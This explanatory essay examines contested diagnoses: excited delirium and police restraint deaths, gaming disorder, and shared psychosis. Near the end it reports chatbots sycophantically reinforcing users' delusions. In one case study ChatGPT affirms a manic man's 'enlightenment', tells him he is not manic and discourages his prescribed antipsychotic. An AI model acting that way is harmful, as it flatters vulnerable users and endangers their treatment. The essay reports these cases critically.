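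To avoid this, researchers would have needed signs that identified the condition before death and did not depend on restraint. They could then have compared how often people with those signs died when police restrained them and when nobody did. Da Silva Bhatia and colleagues found no rigorous study of how often such people died without being restrained.

### Taser and the 2009 white paper

The diagnosis spread partly because it was useful to TASER International, now called Axon, which sells electric stun weapons to police forces and faced lawsuits when people died after officers used the weapons. In 2007 the company bought at least 1,000 copies of the Di Maios' book and gave copies away, although the United States had only about 500 full-time forensic pathologists. Vincent Di Maio also testified for the company as a paid expert.

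In 2008 an institute that the company's litigation lawyer had co-founded held a conference to reach a consensus on excited delirium. The American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) published the results as a white paper in September 2009. The company's medical director and two researchers who worked as defence experts, Theodore Chan and Gary Vilke, helped write it. Da Silva Bhatia and colleagues found no declaration of these interests.

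The white paper offered ten signs:

- tolerance of pain
- agitation
- no response to the presence of police
- superhuman strength
- rapid breathing
- not tiring despite heavy exertion
- nakedness or unsuitable clothing
- heavy sweating
- skin that feels hot
- an attraction to glass or reflective surfaces, or a tendency to smash them

The 2009 "White Paper Report on Excited Delirium Syndrome" acknowledged that the mechanism was unknown and that there was no test. It listed ten signs but cited no research on how accurately they identified patients. A frightened person struggling to breathe under an officer's weight might show half of them. The phrase "superhuman strength" also repeats an old stereotype about Black men.

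The paper also gave a death rate of 8.3 per cent. Strömmer, Leith and colleagues (2020), in *The role of restraint in fatal excited delirium*, looked up the source. The source was an article about people with a first episode of psychosis, and it mentioned neither excited delirium nor any death rate. The number 8.3 appeared in it only once, as a measure of how much the patients' IQ scores varied.

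### Training, treatment and death certificates

Police officers learned the term in training. While Derek Chauvin knelt on George Floyd's neck in Minneapolis in May 2020, another officer said he was worried about "the excited delirium or whatever". Bill Smock, a doctor who believes the condition is real, testified at Chauvin's trial that Floyd met none of the ten criteria for it, according to KSAT's *Medical examiners group steps away from 'excited delirium'* (2023).

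Paramedics acted on the diagnosis too. In August 2019 police in Aurora, Colorado, stopped Elijah McClain, a 23-year-old Black man who was walking home from a shop, and put him in a chokehold. Paramedics decided he had excited delirium and injected him with ketamine, a powerful sedative, in a dose meant for someone almost twice his weight. His heart stopped in the ambulance and he died days later. A Colorado radio station found that medics in the state had given ketamine to 902 people for excited delirium in two and a half years, and that about 17 per cent had complications. Some might have had complications anyway, but medics gave them the drug for a diagnosis that nobody could confirm.

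The term could also hide a treatable illness. In 2010, Martin Harrison told a nurse at a California jail that he drank every day and had suffered withdrawal before, but he received no treatment. Three days later he was hallucinating. Ten deputies shocked and beat him and held him face down until he died. Both sides in the lawsuit accepted that he had delirium tremens, a severe but treatable form of alcohol withdrawal, but Wetli and Di Maio, testifying for the defence, attributed his death to excited delirium. The case settled for $8.3 million.

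In *Excited Delirium, Policing, and the Law of Evidence*, the law professor Obasogie (2025) describes the death of Angelo Quinto, a Navy veteran whose family called the police during a mental health crisis in December 2020. His family says that officers held him face down for about five minutes. The coroner's office, which was part of the sheriff's department (KFF Health News, *California Bans Controversial 'Excited Delirium' Diagnosis*), blamed excited delirium due to drugs. A pathologist hired by the family found burst blood vessels in Quinto's eyes, a sign of suffocation. The first pathologist to examine Quinto had left them out of his report but agreed under questioning that a photograph clearly showed them.

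### In court

Alonzo Ashley died after a struggle with police at the Denver Zoo. When his family sued, a federal appeals court described his heavy sweating as a symptom of excited delirium. In 2015 it gave the officers qualified immunity, which blocks lawsuits against officials unless the law clearly forbade what they did. Obasogie studied federal cases and found that judges often called the diagnosis widely accepted and relied on earlier rulings that had admitted evidence of it. In this way, courts could come to treat a disputed medical claim as established fact without any new research.

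Juries also heard claims of excited delirium. Sheldon Haleck died in 2015 after Honolulu police pepper-sprayed, shocked and restrained him. The officers blamed his death on excited delirium, and his family lost their civil case. Their lawyer said in The Columbian's *Police blame some deaths on excited delirium* that he thought the theory had convinced the jury, though his opinion is weak evidence of the jury's reasoning.

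### Who received the diagnosis

The ICD had no code for excited delirium, so nobody could count the deaths in national statistics, and the figures come from journalists and academics. Newspaper reporters in Texas found that officials had attributed to excited delirium more than one in six of 289 non-shooting deaths in police custody between 2005 and 2017. In Florida, medical examiners had used the diagnosis in 85 deaths since 2010, and police had used force in at least 62 per cent of them.

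Obasogie (2021) collected 166 custody deaths attributed to excited delirium between 2010 and 2020. Black people made up 43 per cent of the dead, and Black and Latino people together at least 56 per cent. Taser use was connected to 47 per cent of the deaths.

About 13 per cent of Americans are Black, so the disparity is large. It does not show alone that medical examiners chose the diagnosis more readily for Black people, since police are also more likely to kill Black people. To test that, researchers would have to compare how examiners classified the deaths of Black people and others who died in custody under similar circumstances. The published case reports are of little help because 57 per cent of them did not record race, according to Strömmer and colleagues.

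### The dispute over restraint

Strömmer and colleagues gathered 168 published cases of "excited" or "agitated" delirium, of which 104 were fatal. Doctors generally use the two terms for the same symptoms. Restraint was used in 90 per cent of the fatal cases, and only two reports of a death stated that it was not. The reports used the term "excited delirium" for 92 of the 104 people who died but only 28 of the 64 who lived. The researchers concluded that "excited delirium" was largely a name doctors gave to agitated delirium when the patient died under restraint.

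Three forensic pathologists in Australia replied in *Scrutinizing the causal link between excited delirium syndrome and restraint* (de Boer, Fronczek and Archer, 2023) that pathologists write about the dead and tend to say "excited", while "agitated" appears mostly in articles by doctors who treat living patients. The difference in deaths could therefore come from who was writing. They also reported that Strömmer and colleagues had counted as dead 43 patients from a study in which nobody died, and 73 from another in which 71 survived. If de Boer and colleagues are right, the death rate in the larger group studies falls from 79 to about 62 per cent.

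They also raise a more important objection, that the database left out many people who survived restraint. Of the 47 people in the 168 cases whose hands and feet were tied together, 46 died. But one source described 214 restrained people, and the database included only the 18 who died, not the 196 who survived the same kinds of restraint. So restraint is usually survivable, even for very agitated people, and the odds of death calculated from the pooled cases are far too high.

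Freeman, Strömmer and colleagues (2023) admitted a few minor citation errors but replied that they had never tried to estimate a death rate. They had asked whether the literature contained good evidence that excited delirium kills unrestrained people. They are right that it does not, and de Boer and colleagues did not supply any such evidence. De Boer and colleagues did show that the study could not prove restraint was the main cause of death, but this does not make excited delirium a better explanation.

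Experiments have not settled the matter either. In 1997 Chan and Vilke tied up 15 healthy volunteers and found that lung function fell by up to 23 per cent, which they considered medically unimportant. Vilke later put up to 225 pounds on volunteers' backs and again found no important effect. In a 2021 study, 17 volunteers had a lasting fall in lung reserves under about a third of their body weight. None of these people were ill, drugged or terrified, so the experiments cannot show that the same restraint is safe for someone who is.

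Researchers' interests may also have influenced the results. In 2021, The New York Times analysed more than 230 papers. Nearly three-quarters of those with an author from a small network of defence experts supported the view that restraint was safe or that health problems had caused the deaths, compared with about a quarter of the others.

### Withdrawal and bans

The American Psychiatric Association rejected the term "excited delirium" in December 2020, and the American Medical Association opposed it as a diagnosis in June 2021. In its *Position Statement, Excited Delirium* (March 2023), the National Association of Medical Examiners declined to endorse the term and asked pathologists to record whatever had caused the delirium.

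ACEP took longer. In 2021 it published a report on "hyperactive delirium with severe agitation" but said the report did not refute the 2009 white paper. On 12 October 2023 it withdrew its approval of the white paper and called it outdated (ACEP, 2023). It also said that members should not use the term "excited delirium" when they testify in court (Johnson, *A doctors group calls its 'excited delirium' paper outdated*).

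That month California became the first state to ban the term from death certificates and police reports. Colorado followed in April 2024 with a ban that also covers police training. The Marshall Project (2024) compares the two laws. In May 2024 Minnesota prohibited training police officers on excited delirium. No organisation formally opposed California's law, but police groups resisted later bills in other states (KFF Health News, *As More States Target Disavowed 'Excited Delirium' Diagnosis, Police Groups Push Back*).

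Banning a term does not remove the idea. In February 2021 the New York attorney general's office recommended that officers learn to recognise excited delirium syndrome. A month later, after criticism, the office replaced the name with "a unique constellation of symptoms", but it still described people who sweated, felt little pain and did not tire.

### The emergency behind the diagnosis

Some of these patients were in danger. ACEP still regards hyperactive delirium with severe agitation as a serious condition that needs trained staff. In 2022 Kathryn Pinneri, then president of the medical examiners' association, said that people with this kind of delirium had also died when no police were present. She added that the cause of death would be the disease, injury or drug behind the delirium. De Boer and colleagues want prompt medical care for every delirious person, and warn that blaming restraint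 for every such death would ignore how much the cases vary.

Doctors still disagree about why agitated people sometimes die suddenly during restraint, according to *Incidents of sudden death during restraint of agitated individuals in Sweden*, a study of deaths between 1992 and 2024.

Recent American deaths in custody have been attributed to more specific causes. In October 2026 the city and county of Fresno, California, agreed to pay $10 million over the 2017 death of Joseph Perez, who suffocated while officers and paramedics held him face down with a backboard, according to EMS1's *Calif. city, county to pay $10M in death of man restrained face-down* (2026). A month later, New York's attorney general brought no charges over the death of Alex Rivera, whom officers had restrained before a paramedic sedated him. The medical examiner attributed the death to an accidental overdose of fentanyl,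 cathinone and xylazine, and a forensic pathologist said restraint was not a significant factor, according to Police1's *N.Y. AG* (2026). The family or another pathologist may still dispute that finding, but they can test Rivera's blood for the three drugs, whereas no test could have confirmed or ruled out excited delirium.

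## Internet addiction and gaming disorder

Gaming disorder, a diagnosis for people who cannot control how much they play video games, grew out of "internet addiction", which a New York psychiatrist invented as a joke. It is now in the ICD-11, unlike excited delirium, which spread without entering a diagnostic manual. The DSM has listed a version of gaming disorder for further study since 2013.

### Goldberg's joke

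In March 1995 Ivan Goldberg circulated "official criteria" for Internet Addiction Disorder, which survive in a reposted copy of his message, *Mensaje de Ivan Goldberg* (1995). He imitated the DSM-IV's definition of drug dependence, requiring three of seven signs within 12 months. The signs included tolerance (needing more and more time online), withdrawal, and spending a great deal of time on activities such as buying books about the internet. According to Harvard Magazine's *Cyberholics Anonymous* (1997), the symptoms he listed also included "voluntary or involuntary typing movements" away from the computer.

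Some of Goldberg's colleagues replied by confessing that they were addicted too, and hundreds of people identified themselves as addicts through an online support group he had set up. Goldberg did not believe in the disorder. He told the Daily Bruin (1998), a student newspaper in Los Angeles, that the internet was about as addictive as work, and that workaholics were only avoiding other problems.

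The confessions are evidence that many people worried about their time online, but not that they were ill, since Goldberg had written the criteria to fit almost any enthusiast. Some families, however, were in serious trouble. Maressa Hecht Orzack, who ran an early clinic for computer addiction at McLean Hospital in Massachusetts, heard from a woman whose daughter left food on the floor for her small children while spending hours in chat groups.

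Orzack and others guessed that 4 per cent of the 20 million Americans then online, or 800,000 people, might be addicted. They based the figure on rates of alcoholism rather than data on internet use.

The idea soon reached medical journals. *Internet addiction* (OReilly, 1996) reported in the Canadian Medical Association Journal that a new disorder had entered the medical lexicon. OReilly later wrote, when researchers and doctors were still asking him for copies, that within a year the notion had moved "from the realm of online joke to serious study".

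Some later researchers took Goldberg's joke seriously. *The effect of physical activities on internet addiction in college students* (2025) calls his message "seminal work" and credits him with a theory modelled on gambling. *Relationship between loneliness and internet addiction* (2024) says he saw internet addiction as a way of relieving stress.

### Young's questionnaire

The psychologist Kimberly Young presented the first influential study, *Internet Addiction*, in August 1996 and published it in 1998. She took the ten DSM-IV criteria for pathological gambling, dropped two that did not suit the internet and turned the rest into yes-or-no questions. She asked, for example, whether people felt preoccupied with the internet, had lied about their use or went online to escape a bad mood. Anyone who answered yes to at least five of the eight questions counted as dependent.

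She classified 396 people as dependent and compared them with 100 who were not. The dependent users spent an average of 38.5 hours a week online for pleasure, against 4.9 for the others, and mostly used chat rooms and multiplayer role-playing games. More than half of them rated the damage to their relationships as severe.

These results were almost inevitable given how she recruited and classified participants. She advertised in newspapers and on campuses, posted in online groups for internet addicts, including Goldberg's, and attracted people who had searched for "Internet addiction". One of her eight questions asked whether the internet had put a relationship, job or education at risk, so the dependent group was bound to report more such problems.

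Young's figures also contain errors or gaps. She reports 596 valid replies, but her two groups add up to 496. She also reports that all the dependent users had at least mild problems at work, although 42 per cent of them were students, homemakers, retired or disabled. She may have counted only people with jobs, but she does not say so.

Young admitted that people with severe problems were more likely to volunteer, that her comparison group was poorly matched, and that further studies needed to test the questionnaire's validity. She still thought her results could guide treatment, and others followed her in adapting the gambling criteria.

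### The DSM-5 proposal

Researchers had already applied the gambling criteria to video games in the 1990s. By 2008 the psychiatrist Jerald Block was urging the American Psychiatric Association to add internet addiction to the next DSM. In an editorial quoted in Konnikova's *Is Internet Addiction a Real Thing?*, he described the addiction as resistant to treatment, with high relapse rates.

An expert group reviewed over 250 articles, according to *Exploring the prevalence of gaming disorder and Internet gaming disorder*. The American Psychiatric Association then included internet gaming disorder in the DSM-5 of 2013, but not internet addiction in general. The same edition classified gambling disorder alongside addictions to drugs and alcohol, which made it easier to think of games as addictive too.

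A diagnosis of internet gaming disorder requires five of these nine signs within a year, as well as significant impairment or distress:

- preoccupation with games
- withdrawal symptoms when the person cannot play
- a need to spend more and more time playing
- failed attempts to cut down
- loss of interest in other hobbies
- playing on despite knowing that it causes problems
- lying about the amount of play
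- playing to escape a low mood
- putting a relationship, job or education at risk

Seven of the nine DSM-5 criteria correspond to questions on Young's list. The other two, loss of other interests and continuing despite problems, correspond to items in Goldberg's parody. All three lists came from the criteria for gambling and drug dependence, so the DSM-5 group did not need to copy either of the earlier ones.

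The five-of-nine rule also allows two people to receive the same diagnosis while sharing only one sign. Nagata, Helmer and colleagues (2026) reply in *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use* that most DSM-5 diagnoses have this weakness.

The American Psychiatric Association put internet gaming disorder in Section III of the DSM-5, which contains conditions for further study. This gave researchers a shared definition to test without making the condition an official diagnosis. The association has never moved it to the main part of the manual.

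### The ICD-11 definition

The WHO held annual expert meetings on the subject from 2014, in cities including Tokyo, Seoul and Istanbul. In all, 66 experts from 25 countries took part (Musetti, Floros and colleagues, 2025, *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11*). The WHO included gaming disorder in a draft of the ICD-11 in 2015, and its member states adopted the finished manual in May 2019. It took effect in 2022.

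The ICD-11 definition of gaming disorder requires three features. The person has lost control over gaming (for example, over when to start or stop), gives it increasing priority over other interests and daily activities, and continues or plays even more despite harmful consequences. The pattern must also cause significant distress or impairment and normally last for 12 months, although a clinician may accept six in a severe case.

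A student who plays thirty hours a week but keeps up with coursework and friends does not have gaming disorder under the ICD-11 definition, because time alone is not enough. The criteria also do not include tolerance, withdrawal, lying or escape from low mood. Musetti and colleagues explain that the last two do little to distinguish patients from enthusiastic players, many of whom also hide how much they play or use games to cheer themselves up.

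The definition of gaming disorder still draws heavily on gambling. In a review discussed by Musetti and colleagues, Floros and Mylona found that the ICD-11 uses essentially identical wording for gaming disorder and gambling disorder. They could find no clear justification or earlier research to support this.

### The open letter and the reply

In November 2016, 26 academics wrote to the WHO asking it to drop its proposed diagnosis of gaming disorder. They accepted that some players have serious problems but said no one had shown that these problems were a new disorder. *Scholars' open debate paper on the World Health Organization ICD-11 Gaming Disorder* (Aarseth, Bean and colleagues, 2017) made three objections to the evidence.

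The first was that the research was poor. Few studies looked at actual patients, and surveys could exaggerate the problem because some people give joke answers. Such answers can greatly distort the results when a condition is rare. If 0.5 per cent of people have a disorder and another 1 per cent tick every box for fun, a survey will give a rate of 1.5 per cent, and two-thirds of the cases will be false.

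They also objected that the criteria relied too heavily on those for drug use and gambling, and could make a disorder out of thinking a lot about games or playing to improve one's mood. This criticism was strong against the DSM-5 list but weaker against the ICD-11 definition, which leaves out most of the signs they complained about.

Their third objection was that heavy gaming might be a way of coping with another problem, such as depression. Treating the gaming would then leave that problem untreated. Ferguson and colleagues later supported this with a study of 3,034 adolescents in Singapore, whose gaming problems seemed to result from mood disorders and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Nagata and colleagues answer that a way of coping can itself become a disorder, and that patients with one psychiatric condition often have another. Both points are true, but clinicians still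 need to know which condition to treat first.

Aarseth and colleagues also expected a moral panic about games to lead doctors to treat healthy children. They noted that some countries already had military-style "gaming-addiction camps" where children had reported abuse. They thought researchers would treat the diagnosis as proven and stop testing it, and that stigma would affect millions of healthy players.

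In 2018 some of the same critics acknowledged in *A weak scientific basis for gaming disorder* that a formal diagnosis could have benefits, but urged the WHO to postpone it. Rumpf, Achab and colleagues (2018) replied in *Including gaming disorder in the ICD-11* that the critics had overlooked clinical and public health needs. They argued that a diagnosis would support prevention and help people get treatment.

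Rumpf and colleagues also warned of bias. They said the games industry might want to deny that gaming disorder was a public health problem, and that scholars of media and computer games might support its position. The industry did lobby against the diagnosis. The Entertainment Software Association, an American trade body, said that "common sense and objective research prove video games are not addictive". But the letter's signatories had said they received no industry money, and their objections would need an answer even if they had. Rumpf and his 53 co-authors had interests too. Many treated or studied addiction, and one, Vladimir Poznyak, worked on the subject for the WHO.

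Musetti and colleagues write that most clinically minded psychiatrists and psychologists favour the diagnosis, while most opponents come from media psychology. Clinicians need a name for the problems of people who have already asked for help, whereas media psychologists survey ordinary players, most of whom are well, and worry about mislabelling them. Kendell and Jablensky's point that a diagnosis can be useful to some people and not to others explains much of the disagreement.

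### How prevalence changes with the criteria

Andrew Przybylski, who had signed the open letter, tested the DSM-5 criteria with Netta Weinstein and Kou Murayama in four surveys with almost 19,000 participants. The first covered 1,247 Americans aged 18 to 24, and the second 1,899 British adults. The third covered 10,009 people aged 18 to 24 in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany, and the fourth 5,777 American adults. Before collecting data for the last three surveys, the researchers publicly registered some of their predictions so they could not later adjust them to fit the results.

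Depending on the survey, between 1.2 and 2.8 per cent of participants reported at least five of the nine signs. Also requiring significant distress about gaming reduced the figures to between 0.3 and 1.0 per cent, removing roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the cases.

Studies that used other samples and questionnaires found much higher rates. The table compares these surveys with pooled results that Nagata and colleagues collected.

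| People counted | Method | Share with the disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Germans aged 18 to 24 | Five of nine signs, plus distress | 0.2% |
| American adults | Five of nine signs, plus distress | 0.3% |
| American adults | Five of nine signs | 1.2% |
| Worldwide, all ages | Pooled studies with stricter sampling | 1.96% |
| Worldwide, all ages | All 53 pooled studies | 3.05% |
| Young adults, many countries | 93 pooled studies | 6.1% |
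| Chinese adolescents | 43 pooled studies | 10% |

Some of this variation may be real, since boys and young men are more likely to have problems with gaming and countries may differ. But estimates from individual studies of young adults ranged from 0 to 63 per cent, and studies that sampled only gamers found higher rates. Even the 1.96 per cent estimate has a margin of error from 0.19 to 17.12 per cent. A government planning services for a million teenagers could not tell from these figures whether to expect a few thousand patients or 100,000.

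Przybylski and colleagues also found that people who met the threshold played more than other players, but their mental, physical and social health did not clearly differ. *Internet Gaming Addiction*, a commentary published with the study, emphasised this result. However, at most about 70 people in the American adult survey had five signs, which is too few to rule out a moderate difference.

According to the Oxford Internet Institute, the same researchers followed the American adults over time and found no evidence that the disorder was directly linked to later health. This is a more serious problem for the diagnosis, because a diagnosis should help predict how patients will fare. But a national survey includes few people ill enough to visit a clinic, so the result may not apply to them.

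There is another reason to doubt that gaming disorder has a clear boundary. *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms in four representative surveys* tested statistically whether affected German teenagers form a separate group, and found that symptoms varied by degree instead. This counts against the diagnosis by Kendell and Jablensky's strict standard, which requires a gap between the ill and the well.

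The diagnosis is also unstable. Musetti and colleagues discuss a study by Hong and colleagues in which 60.4 per cent of people with gaming disorder had a different diagnostic result a year later. The total number of cases hardly changed, so others must have developed the disorder as these people recovered. Many participants had mild problems, which may explain some of the turnover.

### What recognition changed

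Supporters of the diagnosis hoped above all that it would improve treatment. In *Sharpening the focus on gaming disorder* (2019), Poznyak said that inclusion in the ICD-11 would make appropriate diagnosis and treatment easier. The effect is hard to measure because specialist treatment began long before the WHO acted. Orzack's clinic opened in the 1990s, and clinics in several countries were treating gaming addiction before 2019.

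Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps patients change unhelpful thoughts and habits, has the best evidence of any treatment. One review of 21 studies found a large fall in adolescents' symptoms that lasted at least three months, but CBT did not do significantly better than other treatments. Another review noted that many studies had short follow-ups and lacked a control group or random assignment. The lack of a control group is a serious weakness because, if many patients stop meeting the criteria within a year without treatment, a clinic will credit its treatment with recoveries it did not cause.

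Insurance coverage depends on which manual a country uses for billing. American insurers still use a modified version of the ICD-10, which has no code for gaming disorder, and the DSM's version of the disorder is not an official diagnosis. An American clinic therefore usually has to bill for another diagnosis, such as depression.

The critics' prediction about research was partly right. The most commonly used questionnaire, the IGDS9-SF, turns the DSM-5's nine proposed signs into questions, so many researchers now assume the definition that the American Psychiatric Association had asked them to test. But others, including Hong and the German team, did test it. Musetti and colleagues point out that the diagnosis also gave researchers criteria to argue about, and describe a shift from disputes over logic to disputes over data.

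Au Yeung and colleagues cite gaming disorder as a precedent for recognising AI-associated psychosis, because they think its inclusion in the manuals raised awareness. Awareness probably did rise, but they cite a review of how common the disorder is, which is weak evidence for that claim.

The diagnostic manuals have influenced government limits on gaming less than critics feared. In 2021, two years after the WHO's decision, China restricted under-18s to one hour of online games, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. But East Asian governments had been restricting play for much longer. Nagata and colleagues include a 2018 review of earlier policies, such as night-time shutdowns and systems that reduced players' rewards after several hours. Many of these policies worked less well than expected or had not been properly evaluated. The ICD-11 may have given governments another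 justification, but it cannot have caused the earlier policies.

### Orben's cycle of technology panics

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben suggests why researchers keep having such disputes. She cites a 1941 study in which Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children she examined were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film.

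Orben describes a cycle with four stages. A new technology becomes popular with young people, and adults begin to worry. Politicians ask scientists whether it is harmful. Scientists have no general theory of how technologies affect people, so they cannot build on earlier research on radio or television and must start again with basic questions. Reliable answers take years, and by then the public is worried about something newer, so attention and funding move on.

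The history of gaming disorder fits this account fairly well. Soper and Miller published "Junk-Time Junkies", an early paper on video game addiction, in 1983. Thirteen years later Young started over with internet addiction, and the WHO adopted gaming disorder only in 2019, when many parents were already more worried about smartphones and social media. Contrary to the account, researchers did borrow the existing criteria for gambling and drug dependence, but they did so before anyone had shown that these suited games.

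Orben's cycle explains why the evidence arrives late, but it cannot show whether a fear is justified. Of the five signs of a moral panic, disproportion is the hardest to judge here, because estimates of the harm vary so much. Earlier false alarms, such as the addiction to radio dramas that doctors no longer diagnose, do not settle the question either, because doctors do diagnose gambling disorder in people who cannot stop playing slot machines.

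## Shared psychosis and substance-induced psychosis: diagnoses that name an outside cause

Gaming disorder describes a pattern of behaviour and leaves its cause open. Two older diagnoses name a cause outside the patient, and writers on AI-associated delusions often borrow them. In shared psychosis, or folie à deux, a person takes on the delusions of someone close, and in substance-induced psychosis, a drug causes the illness. Diagnostic manuals no longer list shared psychosis separately, but doctors still diagnose substance-induced psychosis, including in patients who were talking to chatbots when they fell ill.

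### Lasègue and Falret's pairs

The review *Crime and Folie À Deux* reports that the physician William Harvey described a shared delusion as early as 1651. In 1877 two French psychiatrists, Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret, named the condition and proposed an explanation for it. Falret's father, Jean-Pierre, had written the 1854 essay against monomania.

Lasègue and Falret distinguished an active partner, who was insane, from a receptive one, who came to share the delusion. Costa Pereira (2006), in *A loucura como fenômeno transindividual*, quotes their conditions for this. The receptive partner had to be of weak intelligence and more docile than independent, and the two had to live in constant contact. The delusion also had to offer the receptive partner something. Lasègue and Falret compared this with fraud, which works only on people who hope to gain, and wrote that nobody yields to madness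 unless it offers a cherished dream.

*Folie a Deux*, a hospital case report, explains that the delusion also had to be fairly plausible. A woman might persuade her sister that lawyers were hiding the family's inheritance, but probably not that the family was made of glass.

Lasègue and Falret thought the receptive partner was "absurdly credulous" rather than truly psychotic, so separation was an important part of the treatment. According to *Shared Psychotic Disorder in Old Age*, the receptive partner's delusions were expected to fade quickly once the two people were apart.

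Other psychiatrists soon found pairs in which neither person had influenced the other. In 1880 Régis described people who lived together, faced the same hardships and became deluded at the same time. A doctor who met such a pair months later could easily mistake the more talkative person for the source of the delusions.

The Swiss psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler, who called the condition induced insanity, thought both partners helped build the delusion, reassuring each other by agreeing and making their ideas more and more systematic. But he believed that a mentally ill person rarely made a healthy one truly insane, and that long, isolated contact more often left milder effects, such as distrust.

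### Companions who were already ill

The DSM-IV called the condition shared psychotic disorder, and the ICD-10 called it induced delusional disorder. Both treated only the person who first had the delusion as genuinely psychotic. The DSM-IV ruled out the diagnosis if the second person had a psychotic disorder before the shared delusion began.

Some early cases raised doubts about this. In the 1870s the German psychiatrist Nasse described a 27-year-old woman who was breastfeeding and had nursed her manic sister for several weeks. The sister bit her on the lip, and the next day the woman was manic too. Their mother had become insane after childbirth, so the woman may have had an inherited vulnerability as well as weeks of exhaustion and a bad fright.

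In *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux*, Arnone, Patel and Tan (2006) looked systematically for such vulnerabilities. They found 64 cases published between 1993 and 2005, analysed the 42 that met their criteria and compared them with an earlier review of 61 pairs.

| Finding | 61 pairs, 1942–1993 | 42 pairs, 1993–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Companion had another psychiatric diagnosis | 89% | 29% |
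| Companion had a family history of mental illness | 54% | 29% |
| The pair were socially isolated | 84% | 64% |

In the newer cases, six of the 12 companions with another diagnosis had schizophrenia, and the others had depression, bipolar disorder or cognitive impairment. The figures for family history are probably too low, because a doctor who does not mention a patient's relatives may not have asked about them.

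Arnone and colleagues suggested that the first person may only have triggered an illness that the companion would have developed anyway. The case reports can't confirm this, because nobody followed similar people who lived with a deluded relative and stayed well. The researchers also argued that the two partners were about equally susceptible, since their psychiatric histories did not differ significantly. But 10 of the first patients and five of the companions had a previous psychiatric illness, and 42 pairs are too few to rule out a real difference.

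Even so, many companions probably got the content of the delusion from the first person, even if some were ill for other reasons. More than half of the newer pairs were couples, who do not usually share a family history, and two unrelated people are unlikely to invent the same persecutors independently.

Doctors treated only eight of the 42 companions by separation alone and gave 13 medication as well. Arnone and colleagues took this to mean that separation is often not enough. But the figures show what doctors chose to do, and some companions who took medication might have recovered without it. The team's earlier finding that symptoms sometimes persisted after separation is better evidence.

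Nielsen and Osler point out that neither the DSM-5 nor the ICD-11 lists folie à deux as a separate disorder. Removing it was reasonable in light of these reviews, because the old criteria assumed a healthy companion and many companions were not healthy. If a companion has schizophrenia, that diagnosis is a better guide to treatment than the partner's influence is, though the doctor can still consider that influence when deciding whether the two should live together.

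### The technological version

The idea returned in July 2025, when a group of psychiatrists, neuroscientists and AI researchers posted a paper online comparing conversations with chatbots to folie à deux. In the published version, *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) argue that a user and a chatbot can strengthen each other's belief in the same idea. Two of them had seen patients in British clinics whose emerging psychosis or mania seemed to follow this pattern.

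The process starts in training, when people rate a chatbot's sample replies and the developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind that score well. Because people like to have their views confirmed, the model learns to agree with them.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her colleagues are plotting against her, and it replies fluently and confidently that her suspicion sounds reasonable. She becomes more certain and says so. The chatbot receives the whole conversation each time it produces a reply, so her stronger belief shapes its next answer. She may also grow attached to the chatbot and talk less to friends who would have disagreed with her.

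Dohnány and colleagues expect the risk to be greater for people with psychosis, who tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. Lonely people may also be at greater risk because they are likely to use chatbots more.

The researchers tested the idea in 300 simulated conversations. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six personas, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. Each conversation began with the user worrying that colleagues had deliberately left them out of lunch and continued for ten turns. A third copy rated every message for paranoia on a scale from 1 to 10.

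A more paranoid message from either the user or the chatbot predicted a more paranoid reply from the other, even after the researchers accounted for how paranoid each had already been. The regression coefficient, a measure of the link's strength, was 0.45 from user to chatbot and 0.37 from chatbot to user.

This is fair evidence that a chatbot can pick up a user's suspicion, but poor evidence for the other half of the loop, because the "user" was also a language model, and language models adapt to whatever conversation they are given. Some of the chatbots also had instructions to reinforce paranoia. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users reveal little about human thinking, and they call many parts of their proposal speculative.

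### The partner without a delusion

Nielsen and Osler object to comparing AI-related mental illness to shared psychosis. In the classic account, a psychotic person passes a delusion to someone who is merely credulous. Nielsen and Osler argue that a chatbot is not insane, so it has no delusion to pass on, and that the user may be far more than credulous. They conclude that the comparison may be "more figurative than accurate".

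Dohnány and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They use words such as "belief" only as shorthand for a chatbot's ability to play a character who believes something. This answers the charge that they think the chatbot is mentally ill, but it doesn't explain how a delusion could start with a partner that has no delusions.

The comparison with shared psychosis works better with the user as the active partner and the chatbot as the companion. A sycophantic chatbot resembles Lasègue and Falret's receptive partner fairly closely because it is docile and always available. Bleuler noticed that a companion's agreement reassures the person who first had the delusion. On this view, the chatbot strengthens an existing delusion, partly by not raising the doubts that a friend would.

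Reversing the comparison also changes what doctors should expect from separation. Lasègue and Falret expected the companion to recover after being separated from the first person, whose own illness still needed treatment. If the user is in the first person's position, taking away the chatbot may remove the reassurance without curing the psychosis.

Even so, a chatbot is less passive than the companions Lasègue and Falret described. It can supply new ideas and practical plans, as happened in one of the first published cases with a transcript.

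### A drug and a chatbot in the same patient

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. At a recreational event he took about ten grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms, more psilocybin in liquid form, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over the next week he slept about five hours in six nights. He believed his brain had been rewired and perfected, and he talked to ChatGPT at length about his "spiritual awakening". His partner and a friend brought him to an emergency department.

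ChatGPT gave him some sensible advice, telling him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But it also told him he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment" and suggested ways to publicise his revelations. When he asked about mania, it replied that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was checking in and wanted care. It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed. He refused the drug and said the chatbot's advice had influenced him.

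His doctors diagnosed a substance-induced manic episode with psychotic features. The symptoms followed heavy drug use and cleared while he stayed off drugs, and he improved without olanzapine in the final weeks. The transcript also begins after the drug use. Shah and Morrin therefore considered the drugs the more likely cause and called any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

Neither the drugs nor the AI seems to have been enough by itself to cause the man's episode. He had taken psilocybin and ketamine a few times a year, and had used AI for several years, without any earlier psychiatric illness. This time he took a large mixture of drugs while under stress at work and in debt from gambling, and then barely slept. The episode may have needed several of these conditions together. Nielsen and Osler think predisposition matters in substance-induced psychosis generally, as it does in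 PTSD.

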